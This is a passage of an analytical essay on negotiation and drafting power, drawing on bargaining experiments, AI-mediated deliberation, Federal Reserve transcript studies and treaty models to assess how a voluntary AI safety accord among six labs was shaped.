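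Unlike a seller, who has to name a price, a drafter can also leave out a whole subject. Some researchers suspect that an early offer keeps negotiators from thinking about issues it doesn't mention. This would be the more serious effect for a safety text, but an experiment in which price is the only issue can't detect it.

Anchoring is also a poor explanation for Amodei's signature. He had already called for a slowdown, so he came to the White House lunch with his own target, and having a target was one of the things that protected negotiators in the experiments. If he accepted a page that didn't mention pace, his reasons were probably political or commercial.

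### The power to propose

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested what a proposer gains when several people must agree. They put students from two Pittsburgh universities into groups of five and gave each group 25 dollars to divide. Every student wrote down a division, and the roll of a die selected one division for a vote. It passed if at least three of the five students voted for it. If it failed, the pot shrank by a fifth and the group tried again.

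In half the sessions, the group voted on the proposal immediately. In the others, a second student, also chosen by a die roll, could send it to a vote or offer an amendment, and the group then chose between the amendment and the original. Most groups divided a new pot 15 times, and the students took home their earnings from four of these rounds.

The standard theory of such bargaining assumes that everyone cares only about money. After a failed vote 20 dollars remain, so each of the five can expect four dollars on average from trying again. A proposer who faces no amendments should therefore offer two students four dollars each for their votes, give the other two nothing and keep 17. If amendments are allowed, votes cost more and the proposer should keep 13.

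| | No amendments | Amendments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's predicted share | $17.00 | $13.00 |
| Proposer's actual share, on average | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Next highest share, on average | $6.62 | $5.47 |
| Predicted to pass at the first attempt | 100% | 50% |
| Passed at the first attempt | 96% | 75% |

An equal split would have given everyone $5. Without amendments, proposers got $3.30 more than that, just over a quarter of the $12 advantage that the theory predicts. With amendments, they got $1.21 more, about 15 per cent of the predicted $8.

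One reason was that no voter accepted less than four dollars on the first vote, though nearly all accepted five or more. But proposers were also more cautious than they needed to be. Judging by how students voted, a proposer who kept 15 dollars and gave two others five each would have won the vote almost nine times out of ten, yet hardly anyone tried it.

Fréchette and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 25 rounds and no amendments, in which a graduate student secretly followed a computer's instructions to make greedier proposals. By the last three rounds, proposers asked for $12.05 on average. Three proposals to split the money $15, $5 and $5 reached a vote, and all three passed. Executives who negotiate for a living may likewise take more than beginners.

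The right to amend mattered most to the students who received the least. In the last five rounds of the first experiment, 65 per cent of proposals left two students with almost nothing when amendments were not allowed, compared with 4 per cent when they were. Students voted mainly on their own share and paid little attention to what the worst-off members received.

Other experimenters have found smaller or less consistent effects. In an experiment by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton, proposers had no advantage, though Fréchette and colleagues point out that it had far fewer observations and a very different design. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, compared two sets of bargaining rules and found that people's behaviour changed less between them than the theories predict. Similarly, in real coalition governments, the prime minister's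 party usually gets fewer ministries than the theory predicts.

In the experiment, three students could impose a division on the other two, but six companies cannot sign the accord on behalf of a seventh. A drafter who wants a particular company's signature therefore has to offer terms it can accept. The drafter can safely give nothing only to those whose signatures nobody needs, such as small developers and the public. The behavior of Fréchette's students suggests that the signatories would not object much to this.

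### A draft that everyone can criticise

In the bargaining experiments the proposer wanted something from the others. Google DeepMind built a drafter with no money at stake, a system of language models called the Habermas Machine. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in Britain, mostly in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group handled each question in about 15 minutes:

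1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model wrote many possible group statements from these opinions. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best.
3. The members ranked several of the resulting statements, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each member privately criticised the winning statement.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked these too.
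6. The members chose between the best first draft and the best revision.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human drafter, a randomly chosen member whom they had trained and promised a generous bonus for every winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence that machines draft better than diplomats, because the human drafters were amateurs and neither they nor the machine had a round of criticism.

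The results on revision are more useful for anyone designing talks. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked a text better just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine was sometimes not given them. Members still ranked the statements revised using the criticisms higher.

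Criticism also helped minorities. The researchers measured where each opinion and each statement lay between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as over-weighting the minority. A drafter of a voluntary accord should give extra attention to the firms closest to refusing, because each firm decides for itself whether to sign, though such over-weighting might be a fault in a majority vote.

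The discussions also moved groups towards agreement. The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group on a question widened by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move towards agreement. Members shifted towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority, even though the revised text gave the minority extra weight.

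The system is built only to write statements that people will endorse. A convenor who needs signatures has almost the same goal, and a similar test at Asilomar favoured sentences open to several interpretations. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones. But Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether a statement specified who must do what, and nobody who endorsed one had to do anything afterwards.

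*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two critiques from 2025 that go further. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the target of a discussion, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against real deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The practical worry is that whoever sets up a neutral drafter still decides what counts as a good draft.

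*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In its design, each participant has an AI agent, and the agents write competing drafts. Six frontier labs could easily find time for the reading, but they could still borrow the use of competing drafts so that no single company chooses the starting text.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

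The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when every seat is full, made up of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could assume that everything they said from then on would be published the same way.

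Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned that publishing the committee's discussions would reduce them to bland statements. Because the committee had not chosen the timing, researchers could compare how members talked before and after.

Greenspan was also the proposer: he presented his preferred interest rate, the others responded, and then they voted. For *The FOMC* (2005), Meade coded the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and found that the committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposal unchanged. In the revised figures, voting members disagreed aloud with his rate 11.8 per cent of the time, and members without a vote that year did so 19.3 per cent. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect.

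This looks like far more proposal power than the students had, but good preparation may explain some of it. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman would visit each governor the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A proposer who does that can find out what will pass and propose it. Zuckerberg also talked with Huang and, by some accounts, with officials before the lunch. Even if his draft survived intact, he may partly have been writing down what others would accept.

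In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared the meetings before and after the discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The result held when they controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change. This supports their explanation, because a general rise in agreement should have changed the votes too. They point out that publication may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

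Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the same event by computer, counting words and identifying topics. After 1993, when members discussed what to do about interest rates, each made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but spoke at greater length and used 45 per cent more numbers. Members seem to have come with prepared speeches and argued less.

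Much else changed in the 1990s, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more.

It did, in two ways. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, the newer members brought more data and raised a wider range of topics. When it moved on to interest rates, they asked fewer questions, covered a narrower range of topics and were more likely to go along with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues call the better preparation *discipline* and the reluctance to disagree *conformity*. To compare the two, they measured whose topics the rest of the committee later took up. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about,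 which suggests that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

The evidence for conformity is weaker than it first appears. Hansen and colleagues found no average change in agreement with Greenspan on their own measure, based on the topics members discussed. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Publication probably made some members more cautious, but the size of the effect depends on how disagreement is measured.

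Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used a statistical model of how members vote to estimate how often they recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008. Publication reduced dissent on average but improved recommendations overall, because gains in recessions outweighed losses in booms. Members who leaned towards high or low rates hid their bias to look competent and impartial. Conformity rose among the governors and fell among the regional presidents. These estimates depend heavily on the model, which infers what the right policy was. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) also disputes the view that publication did harm.

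A committee can also respond to publication by arguing elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 but only four from 1994 to 2013, while regional presidents cast 72 in the later period. Governors share a building and can easily settle matters in advance. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their own results, which are stronger for the regional presidents alone. Still, publishing the transcripts of AI safety talks would probably move some of the bargaining to private dinners, where the idea for the accord began.

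### A one-page draft, days before the meeting

Zuckerberg sent rivals a one-page draft a few days before they met. If such a draft contains a number, the price experiments predict that the final number will be close to it. The draft's structure and omissions could plausibly survive too, but this is an extrapolation.

Judging by the bargaining experiments, the draft should favour its author, but less than pure self-interest would suggest, because rivals would reject terms that seemed unfair. The accord fits this prediction, since all six companies make much the same commitments and each can set its own standards. This is weak evidence, though, because a neutral drafter who needed the same six signatures might have written something similar.

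A company that disliked the draft could write down its own aims before reading it, and ask for a round of written criticism before the meeting. In the British experiments this took minutes, though a company's lawyers would need days. If the results carried over, the revised text would give more weight to a dissenter like Amodei. Judging by the Fed studies, executives would argue more freely in private but bring less evidence. Even that assumes they trusted the others present to keep the discussion private, and the Wall Street Journal soon had an account of the White House argument.

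Experiments with students may be a poor guide to how chief executives bargain. The students bargained for a few dollars, had no advisers, and were identified by numbers that changed every round, so nobody could acquire a reputation. Chief executives will meet again, so a greedy draft should do them more harm, but they are also better at finding out how much they can get. It is therefore unclear whether the students' results overstate or understate a drafter's advantage.

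The British volunteers gave their opinions on public policy but did not have to act on them. A person can endorse a statement about free childcare without paying for any, whereas a lab that endorses outside testing has to let the testers in. Real signatories would therefore presumably object more and be harder to satisfy with a balanced paragraph.

Central bankers are closer to executives in experience, but they share a legal mandate and have to set an interest rate whether or not they agree, while rival companies can end their talks without agreeing on a text. Publication also threatens central bankers less. A central banker's half-formed remark may cause some embarrassment when it is published five years later, but an executive's remark about slowing down together could become evidence in an antitrust case.

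## Bargaining models: who drafts, who must agree and who can walk away

A bargaining model starts with assumptions about what each party wants, who moves first and what happens if the talks fail, and these determine who gets what. Real negotiators never fit such assumptions exactly, and the students in the laboratory shared their dollars more evenly than theory predicted. But a model can isolate the effect of one feature, such as who writes the draft, which is very hard to do in a real negotiation with six companies, a president and a four-day timetable.

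### The drafter's advantage

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) wrote about local public spending, such as American school budgets, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In some states a school board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which may be zero. Economists usually assumed that majority voting would give the *median voter*, the one in the middle, the budget she wanted. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that she can get it only if somebody proposes it. When only the board can make proposals, she has to choose between its figure and the fallback.

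The worse the fallback if voters reject a proposal, the more the board can get. A parent who would like a modest budget will vote for a lavish one if the alternative is closed schools. A highway department can win approval for a more expensive bridge if the old one is falling down. Voters may be better off when the board can levy some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten to provide nothing.

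Oregon offered a way to test the model. A district there could spend up to a limit without a vote, and that limit was based on its 1916 budget and rose by 6 per cent a year. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 base should have had higher budgets in the 1970s, other things being equal. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published.

Their model assumes a single majority vote and a board that wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what voters will accept. Rosenthal later conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of a single vote. Its drafter makes one proposal after another, each designed to beat whatever the voters approved last. If the range of possible policies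 is rich enough, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters can see what she is doing.

That drafter can use a different majority each time. In a voluntary accord, an outvoted company can decline to sign, so the drafter's advantage may be much smaller.

### Six firms and one text

Suppose six firms are negotiating a safety text whose strictness runs from 0 to 10. Present practice is 2. The firms would prefer 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and each will accept any text at least as close to its preference as present practice is. The firm that prefers 3 will therefore go up to 4, which is as far above its preference as present practice is below it. In general:

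> strictest acceptable text = 2 × preference − present practice

| Firm's preference | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 (the top of the scale) |
| 9 | 10 (the top of the scale) |

If all six firms must agree, the text can be no stricter than 4, the most that the least willing firm accepts. A drafter who prefers 3 gets 3, while one who prefers 9 gets only 4. Having the keenest firm draft instead of the most reluctant one therefore makes the text only one point stricter. If four firms could bind the other two, the keenest firm would get 8 as drafter.

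When everyone has a veto, writing the draft helps a firm that wants a mild text much more than one that wants a strict text. What a firm will accept also depends on what the firms already do. If they currently did nothing, the most reluctant firm would accept anything up to 6, because it would have more to gain from an agreement.

The White House accord's light text fits the prediction for a mild drafter, since Zuckerberg favoured light rules. But a stricter drafter might have got only slightly stricter terms, and outsiders can't tell how much stricter because they don't know what each company would have accepted.

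### Leaving out the most reluctant firm

A drafter who prefers 9 could instead drop the firm that prefers 3. The least willing of the remaining five prefers 4, so the limit rises to 6. The five signatories move to 6 and the outsider stays at 2, so the average across all six firms is 5.33, compared with 4 when everyone signed.

That calculation assumes that the five firms don't mind competing with an outsider that follows looser rules. Suppose the competition lowers each member's preference by 1. The least willing member now prefers 3, the limit falls back to 4, and the average drops to 3.67, which is lower than if everyone were included. The effect is large because each point off a firm's preference takes two points off the strictest text it will accept. In this example, exclusion raises the average only if competition lowers preferences by less than 0.8.

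Whether exclusion helps or hurts therefore depends on how hard the outsider competes and on what the text is meant to prevent. If the danger is a catastrophe that any one careless lab could cause, the least careful firm matters more than the average, and that firm is at 2 instead of 4.

The AI cases don't yet test this. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but nobody has shown that the text became stricter without them. Meta rejected the EU code after the text was final, so the chairs could not respond by tightening it. The planned Standards Authority might be a better test if it starts without Meta, since its founders could then choose standards that Meta would have blocked.

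### One text and a mediator

A mediator, rather than one of the parties, can write the draft. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David. Sadat opened with an Egyptian draft, which Begin rejected. Carter's team then wrote its own text, asked each side separately what was wrong with it, and revised it. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe this *one-text procedure* in *Getting to Yes* (1981) and count about 23 drafts in 13 days. The mediator asks the parties for a yes or no only when he thinks he can't improve the text further.

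When one of the parties writes the draft, every change looks like a defeat for the drafter or a favour to a critic. The drafter also has no reason to look for alternatives to a text they already like. In the six-firm example, a drafter who prefers 3 would never ask about 4, even though all six firms would accept it. A mediator who wanted the strictest text that all six would sign would keep asking whether they would accept a stricter one.

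A mediator can also find out why a firm objects, which a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show. A lab that opposes a 30-day wait before release might only be worried about urgent security fixes. The other firms would lose little by exempting those fixes, and the lab might then accept the 30 days.

But a mediator cannot get all six firms to agree to anything above 4, and may not get them to agree to 4. Romer and Rosenthal's drafter knows what everyone will accept, whereas a mediator has to ask firms that have a reason to exaggerate their objections. The firm that prefers 3 could insist that it will accept nothing higher.

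Mediators also have their own interests, and one who badly wants a deal may settle for vague wording. At Camp David, the parties restated their positions on Jerusalem in separate letters. Carter and Begin soon disagreed about how long Begin had promised to freeze Israeli settlements.

Ditchley may have worked in this way on the Dumfries principles, but it has published no drafts. The chairs of the EU code came closer in public, asking for criticism of three successive drafts. But they did not need every company's consent, so the code is not a full test of the procedure either. The best experimental support for the procedure is that the British volunteers usually preferred the version of a statement that followed a round of criticism.

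### Easy music

If all six companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, the White House will probably call the accord a success. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a good reason to be careful about that judgement. The paper responds to scholars who found that states generally keep their treaties with little threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little.

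Downs and colleagues want to know a treaty's depth before they draw conclusions from compliance, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly avoid those they expect to break. They compare relying on compliance alone to the reasoning of a school board member who counts mistakes at orchestra concerts. She hears as few in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, as in a district that has made no cuts. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

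Their model has two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff on imports. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of high tariffs are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut it can sustain is about 37 per cent. The figures depend on their assumptions, but they expect deeper agreements to need stronger punishment wherever a party can gain by cheating.

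They also discuss an international regime that, from 1954, limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. From 1978 regulators instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. The case suggests that a checkable rule with a penalty can work, but it can't show how much the penalty added, because the rule and the penalty changed together.

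The weak point is measuring depth, which requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude.

The audits of AI companies fit their argument fairly well, since companies most often did things that required little of them. But the audits have the same weakness, because if all six companies meet the accord's deadlines, that could mean either that the promises were shallow or that the companies made a real effort.

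Downs and colleagues also suggest that a smaller group might agree on deeper commitments and enforce them if it left out the states most likely to cheat. They write that they "do not know" whether there really is a trade-off between depth and breadth.

### Different duties for different members

Two years later the same three researchers published a model in which the trade-off does exist, because the members of a treaty vote on one policy for all of them. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates the idea with eleven states that want different limits on pollution. In this example a simple majority decides, whereas the original model requires two thirds. If all eleven states join, they adopt the limit that the sixth-strictest wants. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the much lower limit that the third-strictest wants.

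Gilligan argues that this result comes from requiring a single limit. In his own model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and every state it invites must accept. In his five-state example, four states emit 1 unit of pollution each without a treaty and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
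| Each of the three other small polluters | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the fifth state makes the outcome worse even among the states that remain. The three other small polluters benefit when the fifth state cuts its emissions, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts in return. Without the fifth state, the proposer has less to offer them.

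Setting different duties for different firms would change the six-firm example too. A drafter who prefers 9 could ask for 4 from the most reluctant firm, 6 and 8 from the next two, and 9 from the other three. All six firms would be included, and the average would be 7.5. But this assumes that each firm cares only about its own duties.

That is a poor assumption for rival labs. In Gilligan's model, a state suffers from its neighbours' pollution but doesn't lose customers to them. A lab that had to wait 30 days before a release would care if a competitor in the same accord had to wait only five. It might accept the longer wait if the competitor were far behind, but probably not if the two sold similar models.

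Gilligan also assumes that the treaty cannot go ahead while any invited state refuses, a limitation he acknowledges. In his example, the fifth state would be better off outside if the other four went ahead anyway, and a lab can choose to stay out while others sign.

Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful when some can comply more cheaply than others, but that tailoring the terms requires many agreements and therefore more negotiation. Six labs could negotiate separate terms more easily than 150 governments could.

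Later work suggests that timing also affects the trade-off. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in a group of countries' first trade agreement, because a large group wants many different things. They expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements. If AI talks work similarly, a convenor might do better to start with a few willing labs and add others later. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* contrasts narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting with broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. The Munich election accord was broad, shallow and over within a year, but its drafters had limited it to the 2024 elections from the start.

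Sixteen companies at first signed the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own danger thresholds. This is at most a loose test of Gilligan's idea, because in his model the proposer sets the limits and the others can only accept or refuse. The EU code gives heavier duties to developers of riskier models, and it allowed xAI to sign just one chapter, but this flexibility was not enough to bring in Meta, which refused to sign.

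### Performing for an audience

The models so far leave out who is watching the talks. David Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, studies representatives who bargain for people unsure whether their representative shares their aims. If those people can watch the talks, a representative may take too tough a position to prove her loyalty, which makes the talks more likely to fail. In private she can compromise more easily, but the people she represents see only the result and can't tell whether she fought for them or gave in at once.

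In two other models, negotiators are also more aggressive when their own side is watching, but for different reasons. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people at home doubt the negotiator's skill, so a less skilled negotiator bargains hard to look better. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, the people at home can call off the talks after an offer fails. This makes the other side less willing to reject offers, so the negotiator can ask for more and may benefit from being watched.

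Amodei's position at the White House lunch illustrates Stasavage's trade-off. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had asked for ways to control the pace of development. If they had been watching, he might have felt obliged to demand a limit on pace and to leave without signing if he didn't get one. They weren't, so they can't tell whether he asked for a limit and failed to get it or never raised it.

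There are far too few AI cases to show whether secrecy prevents breakdowns. The closed talks in Washington and at Dumfries House both produced a text, but so did the process for the EU code, which was much more open but also included private workshops. If other private talks failed, the participants may never have announced them.

Federal Reserve members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan after they learned that others would read their words, which doesn't fit the prediction about posturing. They may have cared more about looking competent than about looking loyal to a group. It is hard to guess whether AI executives would posture or voice less disagreement if others could read their words, because they answer to employees, investors, customers and governments, who want different things.

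### When the alternative is a law

A firm that rejects a voluntary text may not be able to carry on as before. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while legislators may impose a law if the talks fail. With a single firm, the two sides can always find an agreement that benefits both. The firm generally agrees to cut pollution more when the law is more likely. If the threat is strong enough, the cut may reach the best level for society.

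Agreement is harder to reach with several firms, because each may hope that the others will do enough to avert legislation. This can prevent any agreement, but it does not always do so. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a shared target, and find that some firms still have a reason to take part while others free-ride.

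Suppose that, in the six-firm example, there is a 40 per cent chance of a law that sets strictness at 9 for everyone if the talks fail. Without a deal, the firm that prefers 3 then has a 60 per cent chance of staying 1 point from its preference and a 40 per cent chance of ending up 6 points away, an average distance of 3 points. It will therefore accept any text up to 6. This threat raises the limit as much as excluding that firm did, but all six firms sign, so the average strictness is 6 instead of 5.33.

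The threat of a law also gives the firm that wants the strictest rules, the one that prefers 9, a reason to hold out. If no law were possible, it would accept any improvement on present practice. With a 40 per cent chance of getting exactly what it wants from legislators, it would refuse any text below 4.8, so a drafter who prefers 3 could no longer get 3. A lab that wants strict rules is therefore in a much weaker bargaining position when everyone knows that no law is coming, which was close to Amodei's situation in September.

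Unlike the accord, the EU code has a law behind it, and it is also more demanding, which fits this model. But the two also had different drafters, timetables and participants, so comparing them can't show how much the threat of a law contributed.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may use some voluntary programmes as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out something stronger. This explanation fits the accord better than one in which a regulator skilfully uses a threat, although the president was among those who opposed a stronger measure.

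Firms can also influence the threat of legislation before the talks begin. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a contest between environmental and industry lobbies. The model still predicts a voluntary agreement that is better than no agreement and more efficient than the law. In the American case, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the planned executive order in May, months before the accord. Some threat remained, since Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition to data centres from local people in both parties. But nobody can say how likely the executives thought a future law was, so the model's main prediction is hard to test.

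The accord also differs from Segerson and Miceli's model, in which firms risk a law if they fail to agree. In the accord, firms suggest that governments might eventually turn the agreed steps into law. A company that takes this seriously has a reason to keep the voluntary text weak, because any demand it accepts could become compulsory. The reporting on the September talks doesn't mention any company asking for softer wording for this reason.
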